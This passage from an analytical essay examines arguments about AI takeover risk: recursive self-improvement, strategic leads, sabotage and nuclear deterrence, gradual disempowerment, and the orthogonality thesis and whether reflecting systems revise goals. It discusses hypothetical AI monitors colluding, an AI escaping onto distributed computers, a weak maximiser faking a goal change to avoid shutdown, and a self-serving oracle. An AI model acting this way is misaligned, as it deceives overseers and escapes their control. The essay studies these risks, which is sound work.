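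Now suppose no round can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to produce new chips. The first four doublings take 45 months, and after that speed doubles every three months. At the end of the fourth year the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, rather than infinitely fast. Ord proves that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time if the rounds have a minimum length, and he thinks they very probably do. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate for a while, settle at a new and much faster rate, and eventually level off.

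Evidence on whether this acceleration has started is mixed. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. On 29 November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

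Both statements could be true. AI's help might have been important but only made up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so that progress didn't speed up. Or it might have become important only in the autumn. An interview is also weaker evidence than a measured trend.

Evidence from Anthropic points more clearly towards acceleration. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining the company's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The speed-up estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration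 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's figures to mean that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

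If one company accelerates and its competitors don't, its lead will grow, but competitors can also copy its work. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training such a system, and perhaps the trained model itself. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found cryptographic weaknesses, which suggests that neither company is very far ahead of the other.

### What a six-month lead would buy

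METR measures models by their time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If a rival follows the same path six months behind, the leader's time horizon is longer by a factor of

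$$2^{6/3.6} \approx 3.2$$

This factor stays the same as long as the doubling time does. If both developers sped up to a doubling every 1.8 months, the same six-month lead would mean a factor of about 10. If the leader then reached a ceiling, the rival would catch up. Ord is therefore right that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, but if an explosion ends as he describes, the leader would have limited time to use its lead.

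The best public models reach about 27 hours, so a rival 3.2 times worse would reach 8.5. Tadepalli cites an earlier model of Ord's that assumes an AI has a constant chance of failing for each hour the task would take a person. Under that assumption, the two systems' chances of success compare as follows.

| Length of task for a person | Leader succeeds | Rival succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 97% | 92% |
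| 8.5 hours | 80% | 50% |
| 27 hours | 50% | 11% |
| 80 hours | 13% | 0.15% |

On short tasks the lead hardly matters. On a 27-hour task, the rival fails about eight times out of nine, but with six independent attempts it is about as likely to succeed at least once as the leader is with one. Making six attempts is practical if failure does little harm and success is easy to recognise, as when someone is looking for a flaw in a program. Repeated attempts are no use in seizing a government, because the first failure puts everyone on guard. On an 80-hour task, the leader is nearly ninety times as likely to succeed as its rival, but it would still be foolish to stake its survival on succeeding.

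A moderate lead can matter more than this when one system can overcome an obstacle and the other can't, as was the case for GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models with the simulated network Zero Energy. If a country's defences depended on a network like that, the difference between the models would matter enormously, whatever their time horizons were.

A conflict would also require abilities that these tasks don't measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. War planning involves many judgements that no program can check, against an opponent who is trying to mislead the planner. Ord points out that even an infinite time horizon would mean only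 perfect reliability at the kinds of task METR uses. A time horizon measures the length of the tasks a system can handle, not how fast it works.

The trend may be slower in real work, too. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's results with the tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. This gap alone wouldn't reduce the ratio between a leader and its rival, since it could affect both equally. But Naam also finds that task lengths inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If task lengths doubled only once a year, a leader six months ahead could complete tasks 1.4 times as long as its rival could.

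### Rivals, retaliation and supplies

The rest of the world starts out much larger than any AI project. A participant in the discussion on KatjaGrace's post argues that a project with a billion-dollar budget wouldn't need half the world economy if it could control the right part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal what others produce. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replies that a thousandfold increase in productivity would leave the project smaller than the world's militaries, and that even a project 10,000 times as productive would have only a modest fraction of world output.

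Christiano thinks governments would be more likely to confiscate a rich company's assets than the company would be to steal the world's assets without serious consequences. He allows one exception. If AI research suddenly became far more valuable than anything else, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. This would have to happen quickly and unexpectedly, or others would buy in first.

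The speed of the transition to superintelligence also affects how strong the leader's rivals would be. Bostrom and Yudkowsky developed their ideas when it seemed more plausible that a program could rewrite itself from human level to superintelligence in hours or weeks. Present systems need long training runs, and *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* predicts that the transition will take months or years, with several projects going through it at once. The leader would then face opponents with AI only slightly worse than its own, and possibly much more of it. Defenders could use their AI to find security flaws before attackers do, monitor networks and trace suspicious purchases.

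*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a country would have a strong incentive to sabotage a rival's AI project if it believed the rival was close to a decisive advantage. It could use cyberattacks or physically attack the project's data centres. Large data centres are difficult to hide and easy to damage, so sabotage is a serious threat to a government or company seeking such an advantage. It would be much less effective against an AI system that had already escaped and was running on ordinary computers in many countries.

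Nuclear weapons are the greatest obstacle to a state that wants to dominate the others. An attacker has to expect retaliation unless it can prevent the other side's leaders from ordering a strike, destroy all their missiles and submarines first, or protect itself from the damage. A superintelligence might help with any of these, for example by locating submarines or designing better missile defences. But the state would have to trust a system that had never been tested in a real nuclear war, and one surviving submarine could destroy many of its cities.

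Threatening cities deters a government that cares about the people in them, but it may not deter a system that acts alone and doesn't care about them. Retaliation also requires knowing whom to hit, and the victims of an epidemic may never find out that anybody attacked them. The best reason for such a system to avoid nuclear war is that it needs electricity, spare parts and people to repair things. That reason would weaken as machines took over the repairs.

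Supplies and political will decide many wars between very unequal sides. The United States had complete control of the air in Afghanistan for twenty years, and the Taliban still took the country back in 2021. A new weapon has to be mass-produced, work outside the laboratory and fit in with the forces that will use it. Intelligence can improve all of this, but a side still has to build its weapons before it can use them.

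These wars are less reassuring if the attacker doesn't care about governing. The Americans needed Afghans to run the country and accept its government. A system that had no use for people would not need their consent and could win by killing them. It would then have to do without their work, so its advantage would not be decisive until machines could keep the mines, factories and power stations going. We can't predict when that will be from tests of hacking or persuasion.

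### Losing control without a fight

The case against a decisive advantage relies heavily on AI systems opposing one another. The researcher Stephen Omohundro proposed something like this in a 2007 talk, which a participant in KatjaGrace's discussion transcribed. He said that humans probably couldn't monitor systems that think faster than they do, but that AIs could monitor one another under a constitution that each had an interest in enforcing.

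Rival AIs might side with one another instead of keeping each other in check. Systems with different goals could agree to share what they took from people, and systems trained in similar ways might have the same unwanted goals to begin with. Suppose ten AI monitors each have a 10% chance of failing to report a dangerous system. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If a shared flaw in their training makes them all act alike, the probability is one in ten.

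AIs trying to conspire would each have to find out what the others wanted without alerting anyone, and any of them might do better by reporting the rest, especially if people could credibly promise a reward. Copies of one model could cooperate most easily, because each could predict what the others would do. A government that wants rival AIs to keep one another in check should therefore care more about how differently they were made than about how many there are.

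People might also hand over power gradually, without any AI having to seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI did all of this, those institutions could gradually serve people less well, even if no system had planned it.

AI companies have a strong motive to begin with their own research. According to The Next Web, Google DeepMind's strategy chief, Jasjeet Sekhon, has said that recursive self-improvement is becoming a key part of the case for investing in AI, and admitted that current revenues can't sustain the spending. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that full self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control. Each step towards it can still look sensible, because a company that requires human approval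 for every change will move more slowly than one that doesn't.

This kind of loss doesn't require a decisive strategic advantage. If thousands of AI systems ran the economy without coordinating, none of them could dominate the world, and people might still be unable to take back control. The second premise would be false, but much of what the argument warns about would have happened.

One way to detect such a handover is to ask what would stop working if people switched the systems off for a month, and how long replacing them would take. An electricity company that uses AI to advise its control-room staff could manage without it tomorrow. If the company had dismissed those staff five years ago, its directors would still have the legal right to switch the AI off, but nobody left at the company would know how to run the grid.

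## Asking whether any goal can go with any level of intelligence

A system with a decisive advantage would be no danger to people if it used that advantage well. The third premise is that intelligence doesn't guarantee it would, and the main support for this premise is the orthogonality thesis. Many people expect that a superintelligence would use its advantage well, because they think a system clever enough to take over the world would also see why it shouldn't.

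The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, namely that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". Bostrom pictured intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph (hence "orthogonal"), with a possible agent at almost every point. In a footnote, he added that the thesis doesn't mean it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal.

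The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces the example to a 2003 work by Bostrom. His 2012 paper also mentions an AI that only wants to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and one that calculates digits of pi forever. These goals are deliberately pointless. Anyone who thinks intelligence brings good sense about what to want has to explain why such agents couldn't exist.

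### What "more or less" leaves out

A few combinations of intelligence and goal are impossible. A very simple system like a thermostat can't have a very complicated goal, like making taxes fairer, because it has nowhere to store one. An intelligent agent that urgently wants to be unintelligent and can alter itself won't stay intelligent for long. Bostrom's 2014 book includes such qualifications, according to the reading group's summary in *Superintelligence 9*.

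Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version because he thinks the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that the agent can barely function. An agent that needs twenty years each time it checks what its goal is will never get much done. He keeps impossible goals, since an agent can spend its life looking for a disproof of a basic rule of logic whether or not one exists.

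These exceptions do little to weaken the argument about AI. Wanting paperclips takes very little memory and has nothing to do with the agent's own intelligence. Human values are far more complicated, but they fit inside a human brain, so a superintelligence would have room for them too.

### Making paperclips for money

The simplest argument for the thesis starts with someone who has an ordinary reason to make paperclips. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky imagines aliens who pay people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for each paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. They would study metals, build factories, and remember to eat. He then imagines an agent that does the same calculations and acts on the results without being paid.

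*Orthogonality*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, makes the same argument with tiny titanium cubes. A parent who has to sell cubes to feed a family won't stop just because cubes are boring. An AI whose actions depended only on the number of cubes wouldn't stop either. It might know which actions were most moral well enough to get top marks in a written ethics exam, but that knowledge wouldn't determine what it did.

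Yudkowsky argues that a mind that cared only about paperclips could be a good scientist even without curiosity. He reasons that if a critic of this idea can see that studying electromagnetism would eventually lead to more paperclips, a very intelligent agent can see it too, and will study electromagnetism for that reason.

The argument has a gap, because the parent has a further reason to keep making cubes and the AI has none. So the example shows that the same skills can serve almost any goal, but it doesn't show that a mind able to examine its goals would keep the goal of making cubes.

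### Beliefs and desires

Bostrom also appeals to David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. Knowing that there is water in a glass won't make someone drink it unless they want water. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could learn every fact, including every fact about what people consider good, and still have no motivation to act unless it also desired something.

Philosophers still disagree about this, so Bostrom gives three ways in which the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong:

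1. **Stronger desires.** Some beliefs can motivate by themselves, but an agent could have standing desires strong enough to outweigh them.
2. **Missing beliefs.** An agent could become as intelligent as you like without ever forming the beliefs that motivate.
3. **A different kind of mind.** A system might have nothing that corresponds to human beliefs and desires, and its builders might be able to make it pursue any goal.

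Bostrom doesn't prove that any of these is true, but he needs only one of them. The possibility of stronger desires seems the best supported, because people often do things they believe are wrong. Some philosophers would answer that such people haven't fully understood the moral truth. This objection matters most for a system that can reflect on its goals.

The thesis also concerns intelligence only in the narrow sense of skill at predicting and planning. Bostrom illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would book dental surgery without anaesthetic for next Tuesday to save a little money. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be highly intelligent in the narrow sense.

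### A planner with its goal reversed

AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, makes the separation between goals and ability explicit. It gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives a one-line formula for a simple version of it. Written one round at a time, the formula is:

$$V(h) = \max_{a} \sum_{x} P(x \mid h, a)\,\bigl[\,r_x + V(hax)\,\bigr]$$

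- $h$ is the history: everything AIXI has done, observed and received so far.
- $a$ is an action it could take next.
- $x$ is a possible response from the environment, made up of an observation and a reward $r_x$.
- $P(x \mid h, a)$ is the probability of that response. AIXI considers every program that would have produced the history so far, and gives shorter programs more weight, as Legg and Hutter's measure does. The probability is the share of the total weight that belongs to programs that would answer $a$ with $x$.
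- $hax$ is the history with the new action and response added.
- $V(h)$ is the total reward AIXI can expect from now on, which is zero after the last round of its life.

AIXI considers each possible action, averages over everything that might happen next, assumes that it will also choose well later, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

The goal enters this formula only through the rewards. Hutter's example is +1 for winning a game of chess, −1 for losing and 0 otherwise. If someone swapped the first two numbers, an agent following the same formula would try to lose. Hutter also reports that a single approximate version of AIXI learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, his full account of the model, fits prediction and several other kinds of problem into the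 same framework.

A much smaller planner works in a similar way. It runs a workshop for two days, starting with 20 paperclips and 20 lengths of wire. Each day it can bend four lengths of wire into paperclips, straighten four paperclips into wire, or build a tool that makes all later bending and straightening three times as fast. The planner works out how many paperclips each plan would leave at the end:

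| First day | Then bend | Then straighten | Then build the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bend | 28 | 20 | 24 |
| Straighten | 20 | 12 | 16 |
| Build the tool | 32 | 8 | 20 |

It then chooses the plan with the highest value of $u(n)$, where $n$ is the number of paperclips. If its programmer sets $u(n) = n$, it builds the tool, bends wire and ends with 32 paperclips. If the programmer sets $u(n) = -n$, it builds the tool, straightens paperclips and ends with 8. The two versions of the program differ only by a minus sign, and they make the same predictions and search in the same way.

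The programmer can also change the planner's ability without changing its goal. A cruder version plans only one day ahead, so it doesn't build the tool, because the benefits would come later than that.

| Goal | Looks one day ahead | Looks two days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| More paperclips | Bends twice and ends with 28 | Builds the tool, bends and ends with 32 |
| Fewer paperclips | Straightens twice and ends with 12 | Builds the tool, straightens and ends with 8 |

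The planner works with either goal at either level of skill. Its programmer gave it a separate place for its goal, though. Armstrong points out that the thesis is trivially true of machines built this way, and that neural networks and humans are not. But the thesis is a claim about what is possible, so it needs only one suitable design to be true. Yudkowsky also says that it was never meant to be true of every way of building an agent.

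AIXI is weaker evidence than it first appears, partly because nobody can build it, since no computer can carry out its calculation exactly. But this problem is the same whatever the reward is for, and Yudkowsky knows of no reason why kind agents should have practical counterparts but paperclip maximisers shouldn't.

AIXI also arguably has only one final goal, which is to receive reward. Rewarding it for making paperclips doesn't make it care about paperclips, and if it could get the same reward without making any, it would have no reason to make them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) partly address this in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They allow any continuous utility function in place of the total reward, where a utility function assigns a value to each complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and prove that a best policy still exists.

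"Continuous" here means roughly that two histories must have nearly the same value if they agree for long enough. Without a condition like this, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent values stopping work more the later it stops, but gets nothing if it never stops. Whatever day it chooses to stop, the next day would be better. Even with Wyeth and Hutter's change, the agent values histories of what it does and observes, so strictly speaking it wants to observe paperclips, not for them to exist.

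### From ideal agents to ones people could build

Armstrong tries to get from ideal agents to real ones in three steps, where G stands for any goal that his exceptions don't exclude.

1. **Agents that could exist in our world.** Imagine giving goal G to an agent like AIXI and asking it to design a physically possible agent that would pursue G as well as possible. If it could succeed, the agent it designed could exist, even though the designer couldn't.
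2. **Human-level AIs.** If people can build such AIs at all, they could probably give them any goal a human has ever had, and humans include saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. People will also do almost anything as a means to something else. A designer could copy this by combining a capable system with a simple monitor that punishes it whenever it fails to make progress on G, much as a gunman controls a hostage.
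3. **Superhuman AIs.** Suppose people could build an oracle, a superintelligence that answers questions accurately. They could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G, which would ask what each of its options would lead to and choose the best. Together the two would make a superintelligent system that pursued G.

The thought experiment about the ideal designer comes close to assuming its conclusion, because someone who thinks that no efficient agent could pursue G will also think that the designer would fail. Armstrong's better argument is that this person must also believe that a highly motivated human society with a million years and huge resources could neither build an efficient agent with goal G nor achieve G by its own efforts. That is very hard to believe when G is making paperclips.

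The gunman arrangement works only while the capable system can't disable the monitor, so it is much less convincing for a superintelligence. The oracle needs no threats, but it must be honest, and a superintelligence might choose answers that serve its own aims. Armstrong has a good reply, which is that any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its actions, or it couldn't choose between them. An opponent of the thesis has to explain why this ability would exist for some goals but not others.

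Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail for superintelligences that people design. There might be large categories of goals that none of them could have, or they might all end up with one of a few goals. Many critics have the second in mind, but it is harder to defend because it would have to happen even when the designers expected it and tried to prevent it. Armstrong quotes an online commenter who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry, which illustrates the doubt that greater ability alone would change a system's goals.

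He admits that his case against the first possibility is weaker, and that he has only made the thesis more likely, not proved it, for agents people could build. For those agents he defends the more modest claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on what their goals could be.

### Four claims with one name

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least four different claims, and the arguments for the weakest give little or no support to the strongest.

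| Claim about nearly any pairing of intelligence and goal | How well it stands up |
|---|---|
| An agent with that pairing could exist in some environment | Well supported |
| It could exist in nearly any environment | Doubtful where agents depend on one another or compete fiercely |
| It would be as easy to build as any other | False for any particular method of building AI |
| It is as likely to be built as any other | Almost certainly false, since developers have aims and methods have biases |

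Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguish a weak claim, that any goal can go with any level of intelligence in some environments, from a strong claim, that this holds in nearly all environments. They accept that an AI far more powerful than everything around it could have almost any goal. But an AI that needs others to trust its promises might do better by changing its goal in a way they could see, and intense competition might eventually leave only AIs whose goals help them survive. These examples count only against the strong claim.

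Yudkowsky uses "strong" for a different thesis, that an agent with a given goal needn't be twisted or complicated in any way beyond what the goal requires. Someone can accept this and reject the strong thesis of Miller and colleagues, so a critic of "strong orthogonality" needs to say which one they mean.

Neither strong version implies that all goals are equally easy to build into an AI. *Orthogonality* says that any method of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others. Bostrom thought that a goal like counting grains of sand would be easier to create than human-like values. This is plausible if a programmer has to write the goal in code, but much less obvious if the system is trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Only evidence from trained systems can settle whether he was right about them.

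*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 post, accepts that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser could exist but doubts that training, self-modification and competition would ever produce one. It expects the systems that win out to value intelligence itself, which should not reassure humans. The post relies mostly on an analogy with evolution, and one commenter objects that ants are extremely successful without being clever. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also calls stories about bizarre goals unrealistic, arguing that what an organism learns depends on what it needs. Both mainly challenge claims about how likely such systems are, and neither shows that they are impossible.

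### From possible to probable

Yudkowsky has another argument that is easy to misuse. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible minds, so anyone who claims that no mind has a certain property has that many chances to be wrong. This is an equally good reason to think that minds with strange goals and minds with kind goals are possible. It doesn't show how likely either is, because developers don't pick minds at random from all the possible ones.

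Suppose a training method can produce any of 1,000 final goals, each equally likely at first, and people could live with only ten of them. The developers test each system they train and start again if it fails. A system with an acceptable goal passes 90% of the time, and a system with an unacceptable one passes 0.1% of the time. The chance that the first system to pass has an acceptable goal is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 0.90$$

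All 1,000 goals are still possible, but each acceptable goal is now 900 times as likely as each unacceptable one. The result depends almost entirely on how good the test is:

| Chance that a system with an unacceptable goal passes | Chance that the system released has an acceptable goal |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 90% | 1% |

In the last row the test makes no difference, perhaps because even a system with a terrible goal can work out what the testers want to see. The numbers are invented, and real developers would rather adjust a large model than train a hundred of them and keep one. But the orthogonality thesis is equally true in every row, so we can't use it to decide which row is closest to reality.

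### Neither kindness nor hostility follows

People who find the thesis obvious sometimes forget how many arguments it rules out by denying that a system's goals can be inferred from its ability. One is that a superintelligence would be wise and therefore kind. Another is that it would be superior to us and therefore hostile, or at least indifferent to us, as we are to insects. Yudkowsky draws two practical conclusions from the thesis: people can build a nice AI, and if they try and fail, the AI won't automatically decide to be nice instead.

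Armstrong's examples of clever people fit this. He counts Darwin as very humanitarian and Newton as vindictive, and he lists Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who became the Unabomber, among scientists and mathematicians who did evil. These examples prove little, since they cover only a few famous people, all with human brains, but they make it harder to believe that intelligence reliably improves people's aims.

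If the thesis is false, that might be bad for humans. Yudkowsky reports that Paul Christiano gave some significant probability to the idea that only certain goals can remain stable in powerful AI systems, and that goals friendly to humans may not be among them.

The most common mistake is to cite the thesis as evidence that AI will be misaligned. The usual argument is that a superintelligence could have any goal and most possible goals are bad for people, so it will probably have a bad one. This works only if the goal is chosen by something like a random draw. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* interprets the thesis more carefully, as meaning that intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular goal. Armstrong thinks the thesis matters to AI designers mainly as a warning that they will have to work on a system's goals as well as its intelligence.

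The thesis can still change someone's estimate of the risk. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 50% chance that high intelligence automatically makes a system kind. If it doesn't, she thinks there is a 10% chance that developers will produce a misaligned system, so her overall estimate is 5%. Ben thinks there is a 50% chance that high intelligence automatically makes a system hostile. If it doesn't, he agrees with Ann's 10%, so his overall estimate is 55%. If both accept the thesis, Ann's estimate rises to 10% and Ben's falls to 10%. To defend that figure, they still need to know how developers train these systems and how well developers can check the results.

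## Asking whether a system that can reflect would change its goals

Developers who give a system an acceptable goal still need to know whether it will keep that goal as it becomes more intelligent. Critics of the argument ask the same question about bad goals. People sometimes look back at what they have spent their lives on and decide it wasn't worth it. Critics argue that a superintelligence should be better than people at this kind of thinking, so a paperclip maximiser might one day notice that paperclips don't matter.

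Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, turn this thought into an objection to the argument's logic. Their version of the argument has two premises, one about losing control and one about goals. They accept both, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about control concerns general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it, which includes the ability to reflect on goals. The premise about goals concerns instrumental intelligence, which doesn't include questioning the goal being pursued. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

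### One meaning for both premises

Müller and Cannon argue that one of the premises is false whichever meaning we choose, so using a single meaning throughout does not repair the argument.

Suppose both premises are about general intelligence. A person who grew up counting grains of sand could reflect on it and find something better to do, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why a far more intelligent system couldn't do the same. A defender of the argument would then have to explain why such a system wouldn't reflect on its goals, revise them and act on the new ones, when humans sometimes do.

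Suppose instead that both premises are about instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo is superhuman at Go but has no model of anything beyond the board, so it threatens nobody. Omohundro described a chess computer that becomes dangerous when it realises that securing its electricity supply and getting more computing power would help it win more games. To realise this, it has to consider its wider situation as well as chess moves. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They think that a system able to widen its view like the general already has general intelligence, and they ask why it would stop before considering its own goals.

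Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a massively improved AlphaGo that still wants only to win at Go, and list fourteen thoughts it might have. The standard argument requires it to have four of them, such as that it can't win if someone turns it off and that killing all humans would improve its chances. The other ten include that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal, and that some things are more important than winning at Go. The standard argument seems to assume that AlphaGo+++ can't have these ten, and Müller and Cannon find the line between the two groups arbitrary.

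The line looks less arbitrary if we consider how each thought would affect AlphaGo+++'s chances of winning. Noticing that someone could turn it off would help it win, while deciding that winning doesn't matter would make it lose. A system that thinks beyond the game whenever this helps it win therefore has a reason to think carefully about the off switch, but no comparable reason to think about ethics.

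### Four ways reflection might change nothing

Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals. He considers each of the four possible explanations Müller and Cannon mention for why reflection wouldn't lead it to behave better.

1. **It can't reflect on its goals.** He rejects this, because a system that outthinks people in virtually every domain can do this as well.
2. **It can, but it doesn't.** It would often reflect on its instrumental goals, because choosing good ones is a large part of being intelligent. He leaves open how often it would reflect on its final goals. Humans seem to do this more than other animals, so a superintelligence might do it more still, but the answer may depend on its design.
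3. **It reflects, but it doesn't revise them.** This is the possibility he defends, with some exceptions.
4. **It revises them, but it doesn't act on the new ones.** He rejects this by definition, because in AI research a system's goal is whatever it acts to achieve.

Häggström's definition is convenient, but it means that a system's goals can differ from its own account of them. A system might reflect, announce that it now cares about something better, and carry on as before. Under this definition, its goal would not have changed, and anyone who relied on the announcement would be mistaken.

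He also answers the list of fourteen thoughts. A more intelligent mind is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. AlphaGo+++ could likewise understand the claim that killing all humans has negative utility and reject it as false, since "utility" for AlphaGo+++ means games of Go won. This reading is odd, because people who make the claim aren't talking about Go, so Häggström also considers clearer versions, such as that killing everyone would reduce the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. AlphaGo+++ could work out that this is true and kill everyone anyway, because it doesn't care about pleasure or suffering.

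### Judging a new goal by the present one

Häggström expects a system to keep its final goal because it needs some standard for comparing goals, and its present goal is the standard it has. He imagines a paperclip maximiser that has already made $10^{12}$ paperclips and is considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. If it switches, it will make no more paperclips.

| Choice | Paperclips in the end | Square kilometres of ecosystem preserved |
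|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal | $10^{18}$ | 0 |
| Switch | $10^{12}$ | 100 million |

The maximiser compares the numbers of paperclips, finds that keeping its goal produces a million times as many, and so keeps its goal. An ecologist would look at the last column and want the maximiser to switch goals. Greater intelligence would make the estimates in both columns more accurate, but the maximiser would still choose by the number of paperclips.

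The same rule can also make the maximiser change its goal. In another of Häggström's examples, a stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the maximiser, reads its code and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the maximiser refuses, the stronger AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the maximiser obeys, the stronger AI will build and maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips, about the size of Sweden's highest mountain. The maximiser rewrites its own goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

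It might suspect a bluff, however. Let $p$ be the probability that the stronger AI would carry out its threat, and suppose that the maximiser trusts the promise of the heap and would still make $10^{18}$ paperclips if the threat turned out to be empty. It does better to switch when

$$10^{17} > (1-p) \times 10^{18}$$

which means that $p$ has to be above 90%. If it thinks the chance is only 50%, it expects $5 \times 10^{17}$ paperclips from refusing, so it refuses. Häggström adds that the threat may not work on an agent that follows functional decision theory, a newer and controversial account of rational choice. Part of the motivation for that theory is that an agent might protect itself from blackmail by being the kind of agent that doesn't give in.

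Miller and colleagues generalise from cases like this. They think an AI will usually want to change its goal only if it expects the change to serve its old goal, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly see its goal. For example, an AI might offer Alice a reward for helping it. Once she has helped, the AI would gain nothing by giving her the reward, so she has no reason to believe the offer. If the AI can visibly change its goal so that it hates breaking promises, she has a reason to help, and the AI does better by its old goal.

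This pressure to change is weakest for a system that already has a decisive advantage, but a change made before it gained that advantage could last. Miller and colleagues imagine a weak paperclip maximiser that makes itself care about its programmers so that they won't turn it off. It still cares about people when it becomes strong enough to do as it likes. Faking the change would have served its original goal better. People would benefit from this kind of bargaining only if they could tell a real change of goal from a pretended one.

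### Agents with unclear goals

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't look beyond its narrow goal and see that preserving ecosystems is a better one. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must have been something more like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim, rather than maximising paperclips. On this answer, no behaviour could count as a paperclip maximiser switching to a better goal, so observation can't test the claim that maximisers keep their goals. Häggström admits that his reasoning is a little circular, because it assumes that agents can have stable final goals, which is part of the theory he is defending.

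Humans don't seem to work like this. Häggström thinks we are flexible because we are confused about what our final goals are, if we have any. His example of someone close to a maximiser is a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose. The philosopher Brian Kim discusses research suggesting that people often construct their preferences when they face a decision, which fits the idea that they may have no fixed goal to consult.

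In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung offers another explanation. The human equivalent of a final goal may be a basic drive, such as the need for food or oxygen, which people don't reason themselves out of. But the example of hunger strikers weakens this comparison, because they still feel hungry and yet refuse food for something they have come to believe in, sometimes until they die. If a drive is a final goal, people can act against one after reflecting. Dung also suggests that AI systems may differ from humans because their training could fix their goals separately from their ability to reason.

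A trained system might have values that conflict, and those values may not settle what it should do. Suppose a medical system values both saving patients' lives and respecting their wishes, and a patient refuses a transfusion she needs to survive. The system could decide that wishes always come first, or that survival does, and either rule would change its values. Greater intelligence would help it notice the conflict sooner and predict the results of each rule, but might not give it a reason to prefer one rule over the other.

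So Häggström's reply works well for a system that judges the future by one clear goal, and much less well for a system with muddled values. Müller and Cannon are right that the second system might change on reflection. They still need to show that it would change for the better, since people have also become cruel by thinking hard about their beliefs.

Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, pictures a system's goal moving through a space of possible goals as the system reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the goal could settle almost anywhere. If intelligence always leads to moral goodness, the goal can settle at only one point. There might also be a moderate number of such points, some good for people and some terrible, in which case developers would need to start the system close enough to a good one.

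### Whether rationality requires keeping a goal

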